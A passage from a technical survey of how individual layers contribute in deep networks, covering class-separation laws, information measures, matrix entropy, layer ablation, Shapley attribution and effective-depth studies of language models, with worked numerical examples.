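$$S_w=\frac1n\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(z_i-\bar z_k)(z_i-\bar z_k)^\top,\qquad S_b=\frac1n\sum_k n_k(\bar z_k-\bar z)(\bar z_k-\bar z)^\top.$$

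$S_w$ describes the spread inside the classes and $S_b$ the spread of the class means. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, combine them into a number that they call separation fuzziness,

$$D=\mathrm{Tr}(S_wS_b^+),$$

where $S_b^+$ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when $S_b$ has no variance in some directions. Lower is better.

With a single feature, $D$ is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. Suppose class A has the values 0 and 2 and class B has 4 and 6. The class means are 1 and 5, so $S_w=1$, $S_b=4$ and $D=0.25$. If a layer moves every point halfway to its class mean, $S_w$ falls to 0.25 and $D$ to 0.0625. If the layer instead doubles every value, $D$ stays at 0.25.

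He and Su trained networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They found that every layer multiplied the fuzziness of the training data by roughly the same factor:

$$D_\ell\approx\rho^\ell D_0.$$

The logarithm of $D$ then falls linearly with the layer number, and the correlation between them was between −0.997 and −1.000. In one 20-layer network, $\rho$ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers and fell about 45-fold over 19 layers.

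The pattern is striking because the training loss does not require it, but it appears only under certain conditions. Fuzziness can increase with depth in an untrained network, and early in training the first layers improve faster than the last. In one 20-layer network, the straight line began to appear only after 100 passes through the training data. It did not appear without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each feature using its mean and variance over a batch of inputs. In residual networks, it appeared from block to block but not from layer to layer, and it did not appear in the language model BERT.

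He and Su argue that equal steps make a network less sensitive to errors in its weights. Their proof assumes that an error changes the ratio $D_\ell/D_{\ell-1}$ by the same amount at every layer, an assumption they consider unlikely to hold in practice. They also compared two networks with about the same training accuracy, only one of which followed the law. That network reached 23.85% test accuracy and the other reached 19.67%, but with accuracies this low, there is little reason to expect the same difference in useful networks.

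### When layers make unequal progress

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, found that just as many networks break the law. They used a simpler ratio,

$$D_\ell=\log\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S_w)}{\mathrm{Tr}(S_b)},$$

and defined a layer's contribution as $D_{\ell-1}-D_\ell$, which is the layer gain with its sign chosen so that improvement is positive.

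One study trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, varying how strongly nonlinear the activation function was and how much noise training involved. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the last layers contributed most to separating the classes. More noise evened out the layers' contributions, and a great deal of noise made the first layers contribute most. It made little difference whether the noise came from wrong labels, a high learning rate, small batches or dropout.

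They explain the pattern with a chain of blocks joined by springs. One end is fixed to a wall, a force pulls on the other end, and each spring's stretch represents one layer's contribution. Friction under each block absorbs some of the force, so the springs near the wall stretch less. For example, suppose a chain of two blocks and three springs stretches by 9 units in total. Without friction, each spring stretches by 3. If the friction on each block equals the force needed to stretch a spring by 1 unit, the springs stretch by 2, 3 and 4, starting from the wall. Shaking the chain reduces the effect of friction, much as noise evens out the layers' contributions.

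The analogy correctly predicts how the curves change shape, although this does not prove that networks obey the same equations. Test accuracy was highest when the layers contributed about equally. In a convolutional network whose last layers contributed too much, adding noise evened out the contributions and improved accuracy, as the theory suggests. Equal layer gains therefore seem to be more a sign of well-chosen training settings than a general property of deep networks.

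A larger reduction in scatter is not always better. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023), in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, argue that excessive class separation can lead to overfitting, because features that generalise require some overlap between classes. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) tests whether class separation differs significantly between each layer's input and output. A network can separate training data even when two classes come from the same distribution, which the paper attributes to memorisation. With the true CIFAR-10 labels, the third and fourth convolutional layers significantly changed class separation.

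Scatter can also change without affecting a linear probe. Suppose class A has the points (2, 3) and (−4, −3), and class B has (4, 3) and (−2, −3). The first feature minus the second is −1 for class A and +1 for class B, so a linear probe separates them perfectly. The fuzziness is still 9, because the points vary widely along the line joining the class means. If a linear layer replaces the first feature with that difference, the fuzziness falls to 0 and the simpler ratio falls from 18 to 9. This is a counterexample to He and Su's remark that linear transformations leave fuzziness roughly unchanged.

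The problem is worse when a few features have most of the variance, which is common in the residual stream of language models. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) uses a similar ratio to locate the layers where a model starts to distinguish two concepts, but warns that two layers with the same score can differ in how well the best possible classifier would separate the concepts. It helps to plot between-class and within-class scatter separately. In experiments with networks that grow new parts during training, *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) found that a high ratio of between-class to within-class scatter came partly from shrinking within-class scatter, without a matching increase in probe accuracy or in the number of dimensions the features used.

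### A similar law for language models

He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, replaced classes with the next token. They numbered the tokens in the vocabulary and used linear regression to predict the number of the next token from a layer's features. The state measure is the prediction residual, the share of variance that the regression fails to explain:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\sum(x-\hat x)^2}{\sum(x-\bar x)^2}.$$

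Here $x$ is the next token's number, $\hat x$ the predicted number and $\bar x$ the average. In GPT, Llama, Mistral, Mamba and several other families, PR fell by a roughly constant factor per layer. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, this pattern appeared after about 8,000 of 143,000 training steps. The pattern was noisy in BERT, even with BERT's own training task, and absent in T5, which has separate parts for reading and writing text.

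PR supports a much narrower claim than He and Su's conclusion that every layer contributes equally and that the model reaches half of its predictive ability at the middle layer. Token numbers are labels, so predicting 501 instead of 500 may be as wrong as predicting 40,000. Renumbering the vocabulary would change PR at every layer without changing anything the model does. The effect can also be small, as in GPT-1, which has 12 layers and a factor of about 0.993, so PR falls by only about 7% from the first layer to the last.

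### Why mutual information is hard to measure

Mutual information seems to avoid the choice of classifier. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Z)=H(X)-H(X\mid Z),$$

where $H(X)$ is the entropy of the input and $H(X\mid Z)$ the entropy that remains once the features are known. In an ordinary trained network, the features follow exactly from the input. If the input is continuous and the features vary continuously with it, $I(X;Z)$ is generally infinite. If the input is one of 1,024 equally likely images and no two images produce exactly the same features, it is 10 bits at every layer. Neither value describes what a layer does.

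Researchers round the features into bins, add noise or use another estimator to get finite values that can change. Each choice affects the result, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* traces the long dispute this caused. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) studied small, fully connected networks of up to seven layers on a two-class task. They reported that training first increases the information that features hold about the label, then enters a longer phase in which the features lose information about the input. They proposed this compression as an explanation of how networks learn. Saxe and colleagues (2018) tried different bins and activation functions and found no compression phase with the ReLU.

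A small example shows how binning can create compression. Suppose four equally likely inputs reach a neuron as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and the neuron's output is sorted into bins of width 0.1. Training then multiplies the neuron's weights by 4. Its activation function is tanh, the S-shaped function that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used, which levels off at 1.

| Activation function | Information before | Information after |
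|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.5 bits | 0 bits |
| ReLU | 2 bits | 2 bits |

With tanh, all four outputs end up between 0.9 and 1 and share a bin. They are still four different numbers, so the exact information is 2 bits throughout.

Later work did not settle the matter. Gabrié and colleagues (2019) found that compression can occur with ReLU if the input contains details that are irrelevant to the task. Wickstrøm and colleagues (2023) reported both phases in a larger image network using another estimator, but their estimates violated the data processing inequality at one layer, which exact values could not do. A review by Geiger found that the choice of estimator strongly affects the results. A curve of mutual information across layers should therefore be reported with its estimator and settings, just as a coding rate should be reported with its ε.

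### Usable information and matrix-based entropy

Usable information limits the predictor on purpose. The researcher picks a family of predictors $V$, such as all linear classifiers, and computes

$$I_V(Z\to Y)=H_V(Y)-H_V(Y\mid Z).$$

$H_V(Y\mid Z)$ is the lowest average value of $-\log p$ that any predictor in the family achieves for the label $Y$ when it uses the features, and $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest value without them. Unlike mutual information, the difference $H_V(Y) - H_V(Y\mid Z)$ can grow from layer to layer.

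In the network that tells whether two bits differ, every layer has 1 bit of ordinary information about the answer. The information a linear classifier can use is 0 bits in the raw input, 0 after the linear layer and 1 after the ReLU. It starts at 0 even though probe accuracy started at 75%, because a linear classifier that gets three of the four cases right gets the fourth confidently wrong, and the penalty for that error cancels the gain from the other three. Usable information is a probe measured by its loss instead of its accuracy, and the same checks for memorisation apply.

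Matrix-based entropy needs neither labels nor a classifier. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use it to connect many measures of layer quality. Take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$ and divide them by their sum to get shares $p_i$. Then

$$S_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^\alpha,$$

which approaches $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the value they normally use. The entropy is zero if all the vectors lie along one line, and it is highest if they spread equally in every direction.

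For the earlier example of two classes of unit vectors, the shares are 0.85 and 0.15 when the classes are 45° apart, and the entropy is 0.42 nats. At 90°, the shares are equal and the entropy is 0.69 nats. Like the coding rate $R$, the entropy rises as the features spread out. But doubling every vector leaves the shares unchanged, so the entropy needs no common scale or ε.

One long vector can greatly distort the entropy. A hundred token vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another have an entropy of 4.61 nats. If one of them grows to length 100, it has 99% of the total squared length, and the entropy drops to 0.10 nats even though the other 99 are unchanged. A high entropy can also be misleading, since random noise spreads in all directions.

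### InfoRidge and the last layer

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, use matrix-based entropy to estimate how much a layer's features reveal about the next token. Their method, InfoRidge, has four steps:

1. Take the features of the last token from $N$ prompts and scale each vector to length 1.
2. Compute the similarity $\exp(-\|z_i-z_j\|^2/2)$ for every pair and divide the resulting matrix by $N$. Call it $G_Z$.
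3. Do the same with the embeddings of the correct next tokens, the vectors by which the model represents them at its input, to get $G_Y$.
4. Compute $I(Z;Y)\approx H(G_Z)+H(G_Y)-H(G_Z\circ G_Y)$. The symbol $\circ$ multiplies matching entries, and $H$ is the matrix-based entropy after rescaling the eigenvalues to sum to 1.

They call the result predictive information. They also apply the method to the vector that a layer adds, $Z_\ell-Z_{\ell-1}$, and call this the incremental information gain. It differs from a layer gain. If a layer just added a second copy of its input, the added vectors would contain as much information about the next token as the input did, so the incremental information gain would be high, but the layer gain would be zero.

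Chang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on several tasks. Predictive information usually peaked in the upper middle layers and then declined. In one task, a 12-layer GPT-2 continued number sequences that wrap around after 13 values. The researchers tested it on new sequences of this kind and on sequences that wrap around after a different number of values, and read its answers directly from a given layer.

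| Layer | Predictive information | Accuracy, 13 values | Accuracy, other numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

They read the decline after layer 10 as a shift from generalisation to memorisation. The last two layers do show some specialisation, since they raise accuracy on the familiar sequences by about 40 points, but they lower it on the unfamiliar ones by only about 7.

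The estimate for layer 12 must be too low, because with 13 equally likely answers, features that give 93% accuracy must hold at least 2.1 nats of information about the answer. One possible explanation is that vectors in the final layer all point in similar directions. Every entry of $G_Z$ would then be close to $1/N$, and the estimate would be close to zero even if small differences between the vectors identified the answer. Two other similarity functions gave the same trend, but nearly parallel vectors would affect those too.

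A second experiment gives more direct support for specialisation. Chang and colleagues froze the model and trained only a single multiplier per layer, which scales that layer's contribution to the residual stream. The final layers' multipliers were relatively high after training on familiar data and lower after training on unfamiliar data. On one set of common-sense questions, training the multipliers on unfamiliar data raised Llama's accuracy on such data from 0% to 21.1%.

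### Dimension, curvature and similarity

The intrinsic dimension of a representation is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on the surface where the features lie. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, although the circle itself takes up two dimensions. A common estimate uses the distances $r_{i1}$ and $r_{i2}$ from each of $N$ points to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

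$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_i\ln(r_{i2}/r_{i1})}.$$

In $d$-dimensional data, the number of points within a distance $r$ of a given point grows like $r^d$, so when $d is high, the second-nearest neighbour tends to be only slightly further away than the nearest. If the logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first averages 0.1, the estimate of $d$ is 10. The estimate needs no labels, but it requires a dense sample and reflects only very short distances, where slight noise can make the data appear to have more dimensions. A fall in dimension is also ambiguous, since a layer may have discarded either noise or something useful.

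Curvature describes how features change from token to token within one text. With $v_k=z_{k+1}-z_k$ as the step from token $k$ to the next, the average curvature of a text with $L$ tokens is

$$\bar C=\frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{k=1}^{L-2}\arccos\frac{v_{k+1}^\top v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}.$$

It is 0 for a straight path and about 1.57 if every turn is a right angle. Only the directions of the steps count, so a sharp turn between two tiny steps matters as much as one between two large ones.

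Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two layers. After subtracting the mean from each representation, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Z_a,Z_b)=\frac{\|Z_aZ_b^\top\|_F^2}{\|Z_aZ_a^\top\|_F\,\|Z_bZ_b^\top\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. The layers can have different widths. In the two-bit network, CKA is 0.71 between the raw input and the output of the linear layer, and 0.89 between that output and the output of the ReLU. The linear layer therefore changes the arrangement more, although the whole gain in probe accuracy comes from the ReLU. CKA gives the most weight to directions with high variance, so it can be close to 1 even if a layer changes a small feature that decides the answer. It also measures only the size of a change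 and not whether the change helps.

### Middle layers compared with the last

Skean and colleagues tested whether the last layer of a language model gives the best features for other tasks. They used transformers (Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and versions of Llama adapted for text embedding) and Mamba, which processes text through a running state instead of attention. They took features from every layer and scored them on 32 English tasks from a standard benchmark: ten on classification, nine on judging how similar two sentences are, six on clustering, four on reranking search results and three on deciding whether two texts match.

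In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. Part of any advantage on a single task could come from choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores. Averaging over 32 tasks reduces this effect.

A language model's last layer prepares its features for predicting the next token, which is different from summarising a whole text. Someone classifying documents may do well to use features from a middle layer, but generating text still requires the later layers, so the result doesn't mean that they do harm.

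They also computed seven measures at each layer. Prompt entropy is the matrix-based entropy of the tokens within one text, and dataset entropy is the matrix-based entropy of the average vectors of many texts. Effective rank and curvature describe geometry. InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME test whether a text's features stay similar after adding typing errors.

In Pythia-410M, all the measures were strongly related to average task performance across layers, especially DiME, curvature and InfoNCE. In BERT, LiDAR and dataset entropy had the strongest relationships. These results rest on a small number of layers in each model, and any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to be correlated. Most rank correlations in Pythia were negative, so layers with lower entropy tended to do better, even though Skean and colleagues associate higher entropy with more robust features in their theoretical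 section. They also state there that effective rank never exceeds the exponential of the entropy. With the usual definition of effective rank, it is never smaller than the exponential. For the two classes 45° apart, the effective rank is 1.83 and the exponential is 1.52.

Prompt entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, changed less in Mamba and stayed high in BERT. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and grew during training, while the earliest layers changed little after the first phase of training. Within each layer, entropy fell mainly at the steps that add a component's output to the residual stream.

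Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as the model filtering out details. The dip could also occur because a few very long token vectors dominate the entropy, as in the example of 100 tokens. Chang and colleagues cite work by Queipo-de Llano and others (2026) that connects compression in the middle layers to attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention. Recomputing the entropy without the longest token vectors would help distinguish the two explanations.

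In four of five vision transformers, accuracy on ImageNet rose all the way to the last layers. The fifth, AIM, had an entropy dip and its best accuracy in the middle layers. AIM learns by predicting the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token. This suggests that the training task matters more than whether the data are text or images, although AIM was the only image model in the comparison trained this way.

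### Trained layers compared with random ones

Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network had random weights in every layer. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, from October 2026, randomises only one layer at a time, so the trained and random versions of a layer receive the same input from the trained layers before it.

A linear decoder reconstructs the layer's input patches from its output, and recoverability is the share of their variance that the decoder reproduces on new images:

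$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the patches}}.$$

The study covers nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and four trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. In seven of the ImageNet networks, the decoder recovered nearly all the variance at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position, but only 10% to 40% at the last such layer. Without a baseline, this drop does not show that the networks learn to discard their input.

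Comparison with random layers, however, showed that most of the fall in recoverability with depth had a source other than training. Averaged over layers, recoverability with trained weights minus that with random weights ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a residual network for CIFAR-10. The difference was negative in 10 of the 13 networks, so training usually made the input slightly harder to recover. The best predictor of recoverability was the number of important directions of variation in the input per output feature. For example, four layers in ResNet-50 each take patches of 1,152 numbers and output 128 features, but their recoverability was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The second layer's input varied in only about half as many directions as the first's.

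The baseline also showed that the difference in recoverability between tasks came from the inputs to the layers rather than from what the layers had learned. In the last layer of a network called VGG16, recoverability was 0.98 after training on 10 classes and 0.75 after training on 100. Averaged over the network, the difference between the two tasks was 0.124 with trained layers and 0.123 with random ones.

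A small difference in recoverability between trained and random weights can hide larger effects that cancel out. In ResNet-50, the average difference was only −0.003. Giving a random layer the trained weights' input and output directions raised recoverability by 0.035. Giving it the trained weights' pattern of stretching instead lowered recoverability by 0.021, and matching how often each feature is active lowered it by 0.022.

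Recoverability also depends on the decoder, and stronger decoders often recover more. Switching from the linear decoder to the largest one kept the sign of the difference between trained and random weights in 18 of 20 cases. Recoverability, measured by $R^2$, can rank layers differently from mutual information because $R^2$ gives more weight to directions with high variance, while mutual information counts every direction that stands out from the noise. In 6 of 16 comparisons calculated for four layers with added noise, one measure was higher for trained filters and the other was higher for random filters.

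### How the measures compare

The two-bit network shows how far the measures can diverge. Its linear layer brings the two "same" inputs together, and its ReLU makes the classes linearly separable.

| Measure | Raw bits | After the linear layer | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Usable information (linear) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information with the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
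| Within-class over between-class scatter | infinite | infinite | 2 |
| Matrix-based entropy (nats) | 0.56 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Rate reduction (nats) | 0.088 | 0.255 | 0.294 |

The scatter ratio starts out infinite because both classes have the same mean. Matrix-based entropy falls to zero at the linear layer, which could be mistaken for damage even though the network needs that layer. The probe result does not change there. Rate reduction is the only measure in the table that improves at both layers.

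The drawback is that rate reduction changes when all the features double in length. The other measures do not, although a probe's result can depend on scale if its training penalises large weights. Rotating a layer's features leaves all these measures unchanged, so they cannot identify what a single neuron represents.

| Measure | Needs labels | Unaffected by doubling | How it can mislead as a network improves |
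|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Yes | Accuracy in early layers can fall during training |
| Scatter ratio | Yes | Yes | Can worsen while the classes stay linearly separable |
| Matrix-based entropy | No | Yes | Fell in Pythia's middle layers during training |
| Predictive information (InfoRidge) | Yes, the next token | Yes | Fell at GPT-2's last layer while accuracy rose |
| Input recoverability | No | Yes | Training lowered it in 10 of 13 networks |
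| Intrinsic dimension | No | Yes | Falls when a layer removes irrelevant variation |
| Curvature | No, but needs token order | Yes | Can rise when features track individual words more closely |
| CKA between layers | No | Yes | Can fall when a layer makes a useful change |
| Rate reduction | Yes, or a set of subspaces | No | Falls when each class shrinks to a point, as in neural collapse |

For a classifier, it is sensible to combine a linear probe, within-class and between-class scatter plotted separately, and rate reduction at a fixed scale, each compared against baselines with random labels and random weights. If probe accuracy stays flat while rate reduction rises, the layer may be preparing the features for a later step. Testing this requires changing the layer and observing the effect on the output.

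## Removing layers and tracing their effects

A probe can find information in a layer's features that the rest of the network never uses. To find out what the output depends on, a researcher has to change the layer and run the network again. The size of the effect depends on how the researcher removes the layer.

### Five ways to take a layer out

In a network with skip connections, each layer adds a vector to the residual stream. Five interventions change that vector:

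- Skipping adds nothing.
- Mean replacement adds the layer's average output over many inputs.
- Patching adds the output that the layer had on a different input.
- Resetting returns the layer's weights to their values before training.
- Lowering the rank replaces a weight matrix with the closest matrix that has fewer independent directions.

All five keep the input, the earlier layers and the weights of the later layers fixed, while the later layers recompute their outputs from the changed stream. They differ in how much of the layer's own work they preserve, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer receives $(1, s)$, where $s$ is 1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The layer multiplies the first number by 5 and the second by 1, and writes the result into two empty entries of the stream. The rest of the network adds the two entries, subtracts 5, and answers "yes" if the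 score is positive. For an input whose answer is "yes":

| Intervention | Vector added | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) | 1 |
| Skip the layer | (0, 0) | −5 |
| Replace with the mean | (5, 0) | 0 |
| Patch from a "no" input | (5, −1) | −1 |
| Patch from another "yes" input | (5, 1) | 1 |
| Reset the multipliers to 0.3 and −0.2 | (0.3, −0.2) | −4.9 |
| Lower the rank to 1 | (5, 0) | 0 |

The intact network produces only scores of 1 and −1. Skipping the layer gives a score of −5, mainly because it removes the 5 that the layer adds to every input regardless of the answer. A large effect from skipping may therefore show only that the later layers failed on a stream unlike any in training. Resetting the layer to its starting weights has the same problem if those weights are small, but it does test what training added to the layer.

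Mean replacement keeps the constant 5, but the average of many real outputs may not resemble any of them. Here the average is (5, 0), which this layer never produces. Patching inserts a real output from another input, but that output may not fit the rest of the stream, which still comes from the original input. Patching also misses anything the two inputs have in common, as the second "yes" input shows. Lowering the rank keeps the strongest directions, which here make up 96% of the weights' squared size, but it removes the direction that decides the answer.

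Researchers often patch the entire stream at one token instead of a single layer's output. This tests everything that all the earlier layers have written there. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, score such a patch by how far it restores the original answer. Let $D$ be the original answer's score minus the score of the answer to an altered input. The recovery is

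$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}}-D_{\text{altered}}},$$

with negative values set to zero. If $D$ is 4 on the original input, −2 on the altered one and 1 after the patch, the recovery is one half.

### Direct and indirect effects

The stream at the end of the network is the sum of the starting vector and everything the blocks have added. If the score of an answer is the inner product of that sum with a fixed vector $w$, the score splits into one term per block:

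$$w^\top h_L = w^\top h_0 + \sum_{\ell} w^\top f_\ell,$$

where $f_\ell$ is the vector that block $\ell$ adds. The term $w^\top f_\ell$ is the block's direct effect. The block also changes the input of later blocks and so changes what they add, which is its indirect effect. Skipping the block removes both.

The two can have opposite signs. For example, suppose a stream with two entries starts at (1, 0), and the score is the first entry. Block 1 adds (2, 1). Block 2 adds twice the second entry to the second entry. Block 3 subtracts the second entry from the first. The stream goes from (1, 0) to (3, 1), then (3, 3), then (0, 3), so the final score is 0.

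| Block | Vector added | Direct effect | Score if skipped | Total effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | +2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | (−3, 0) | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Block 1 adds 2 to the score directly, but removing it raises the score because the 1 it writes into the second entry causes block 3 to subtract 3. The direct effects sum to −1, the score's change from start to finish. The total effects sum to −6 because skipping any one of the three blocks undoes some of the same subtraction.

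We can also trace the indirect effect along separate paths. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) uses a local test that subtracts an earlier layer's contribution from the input of one later layer, leaving the outputs of the layers in between unchanged. If we subtract block 1's vector from the input of block 3, the second entry falls from 3 to 2, and block 3 subtracts 2 instead of 3. So 1 of the 3 points of indirect effect goes straight from block 1 to block 3, and the other 2 go through block 2.

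### Normalisation and compensation

Transformers rescale the final vector before computing scores, so the sum above is not exact. Suppose two blocks add (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the network divides the result by its length, 5. The score, again the first entry, is then 0.6. Without the second block it would be 1, so that block lowers the score by 0.4 even though it adds nothing to the first entry. Holding the divisor at 5 gives contributions of 0.6 and 0, which sum to the score but leave out the second block's effect on the divisor.

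Each block also normalises its own input. Csordás and colleagues point out that at the start of training all blocks therefore add vectors of about the same expected length, while the stream grows with each block. Later layers therefore change the stream's direction less unless their weights grow too, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages that growth.

Later layers can also make up for a missing one. Suppose block 1 adds 3 to a score and block 2 adds whatever is needed to bring it to 4, normally 1. If we skip block 1, block 2 adds 4 and the output stays the same, so block 1 has a direct effect of 3 but a removal effect of zero. Skipping both blocks would show that the pair matters. Real models show some dependence of this kind. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* removed layers one after another and found that removing one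 could raise or lower the importance of another. Normalisation can produce a similar result without any learned backup, since removing one vector shortens the stream and enlarges the share of those that remain.

### Sharing credit among layers

Removal effects count redundant layers too little and count layers that work only together more than once. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the total exactly. One adds the layers in every possible order, records how much each layer changes the result when it joins, and averages over the orders. For two layers, with $v$ as the accuracy when only the listed layers are active, layer 1 receives

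$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(1)-v(\text{none})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(1,2)-v(2)\big].$$

The network from the first section, which detects whether two bits differ, has an accuracy of 75% with neither layer, 50% with only layer 1, 75% with only layer 2 and 100% with both. Adding layer 1 first lowers accuracy by 25 points, and adding it second raises accuracy by 25, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. Layer 2 adds nothing if it is added first and 50 points if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 25. The Shapley values sum to the 25 points that the two layers add together, whereas the removal effects sum to 75. Removing layer 2 from the full network lowers accuracy by 50 points, and removing layer 1 lowers it by 25, even though layer 1 has a Shapley value of zero.

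Calculating exact Shapley values for 32 layers would require testing about 4.3 billion combinations of layers, so researchers estimate the values by sampling the orders in which layers are removed. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the method in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose 32 layers each contain eight alternative MLPs called experts. Averaged by layer, the experts in the first few layers mattered for every task. Beyond those, arithmetic relied mostly on the middle layers, while recalling capital cities relied on the last layers and hardly used the middle ones. These averages exclude the attention parts of the layers.

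Dixit and colleagues also found a lot of redundancy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model got about 65% right. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by only 14%, about as much as removing a single top expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

Integrated gradients need far fewer runs of the network. The method moves a layer's features $z$ in a straight line from a baseline $z'$, often all zeros, to their real values, and adds up the gradient of the score $F$ along the way:

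$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(z_i-z'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\big(z'+t(z-z')\big)\,dt.$$

These contributions sum to $F(z)-F(z')$, a property called completeness. For example, if $F=z_1z_2$ and the features are 2 and 3, each feature receives 3, and the total is the correct 6. Multiplying each feature by its gradient at the end point would give 6 for each, or 12 in total.

Completeness applies to the features within one layer. The features of layer 5 and of layer 8 each account for the whole score relative to their own baseline, so comparing the totals can't show which layer contributed more. To compare layers, one can scale each block's output by a multiplier and integrate as all the multipliers rise together from 0 to 1. In the three-block example, this gives +0.83, −0.67 and −1.17, which sum to −1. Block 1 gets positive credit even though removing it raises the score. The Shapley values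 are identical here because the score is a sum of products of the multipliers.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) used integrated gradients to measure contributions to the top answer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The contributions were concentrated in fewer channels (sets of features from the same filter) in deeper layers. In early layers, channels that strongly supported the top answer at some positions in the picture also tended to oppose it strongly at others, but this link weakened with depth. Neither trend is visible in the activations alone, which are never negative after a ReLU.

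### Do later layers contribute less?

Csordás and colleagues applied several of these tests to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mostly using Llama 3.1 70B on ten random GSM8K problems. They first divided the length of each layer's added vector by the length of the stream. This ratio fell sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. At about the point where the ratio fell, the added vectors changed from mostly pointing against the stream, which suggests erasing features, to pointing along it, which suggests strengthening them.

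They then skipped each layer in turn and measured how much every later layer's added vector changed, relative to its normal length. They took the largest change over all tokens and prompts so that a rarely used connection would still show up. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the layers after it, but it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers are therefore needed to predict the next word, but they work mostly independently of one another.

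The difference was larger for future tokens, which they tested by skipping a layer only up to some position in the text and measuring the effect after that position. Most layers in the second half had almost no effect on these later tokens. Part of this decline follows from the architecture, since a layer's output can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and the last layer has none above it. That constraint does not explain a sharp drop at the middle, where half the layers are still above.

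To see what the second half of the network does, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate stream as if the remaining layers added nothing. From around the middle onwards, the lens's predictions quickly approached the model's final ones. They conclude that the second half mainly refines next-token probabilities.

If models solve a problem by combining partial results, harder problems should need later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on future tokens. The score stayed about the same across maths problems of different difficulty and across questions that required different numbers of facts. They also replaced the residual stream at single tokens with an average. In arithmetic problems, Llama stopped depending on the tokens of early and late calculation steps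 at about the same depth, near the middle of the network.

Finally, they asked whether a deeper model computes anything that a shallower one does not. They trained 1,344 linear maps, one from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers), and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's stream. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through one model corresponded to a layer halfway through the other. They interpret this as the larger model spreading the same computation over more steps. However, the larger model could still be doing new computation in whatever the maps fail to predict, and they tested only this pair of models.

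Not every model followed the pattern. Qwen 3 32B used all its layers, which mostly gathered information separately until about layer 40, where the model began combining information across tokens. Small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later calculation steps. Among 132 published models, deeper ones performed better even after accounting for width, so the extra layers are useful in some way.

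### Later work on effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) repeated many of these tests on Qwen 2.5 models in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*. They defined effective depth as the layer where a model changes from building features to refining its answer, and located it in three ways: where the added vectors start to point along the stream, where the distance between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction has halved, and where the five most likely tokens under the logit lens begin to overlap with the final five. The table shows the results on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, with the share of all layers in brackets.

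| Model | Layers | Direction of added vectors | Half the distance | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 28 | 16 (0.61) | 20 (0.75) | 23 (0.86) |
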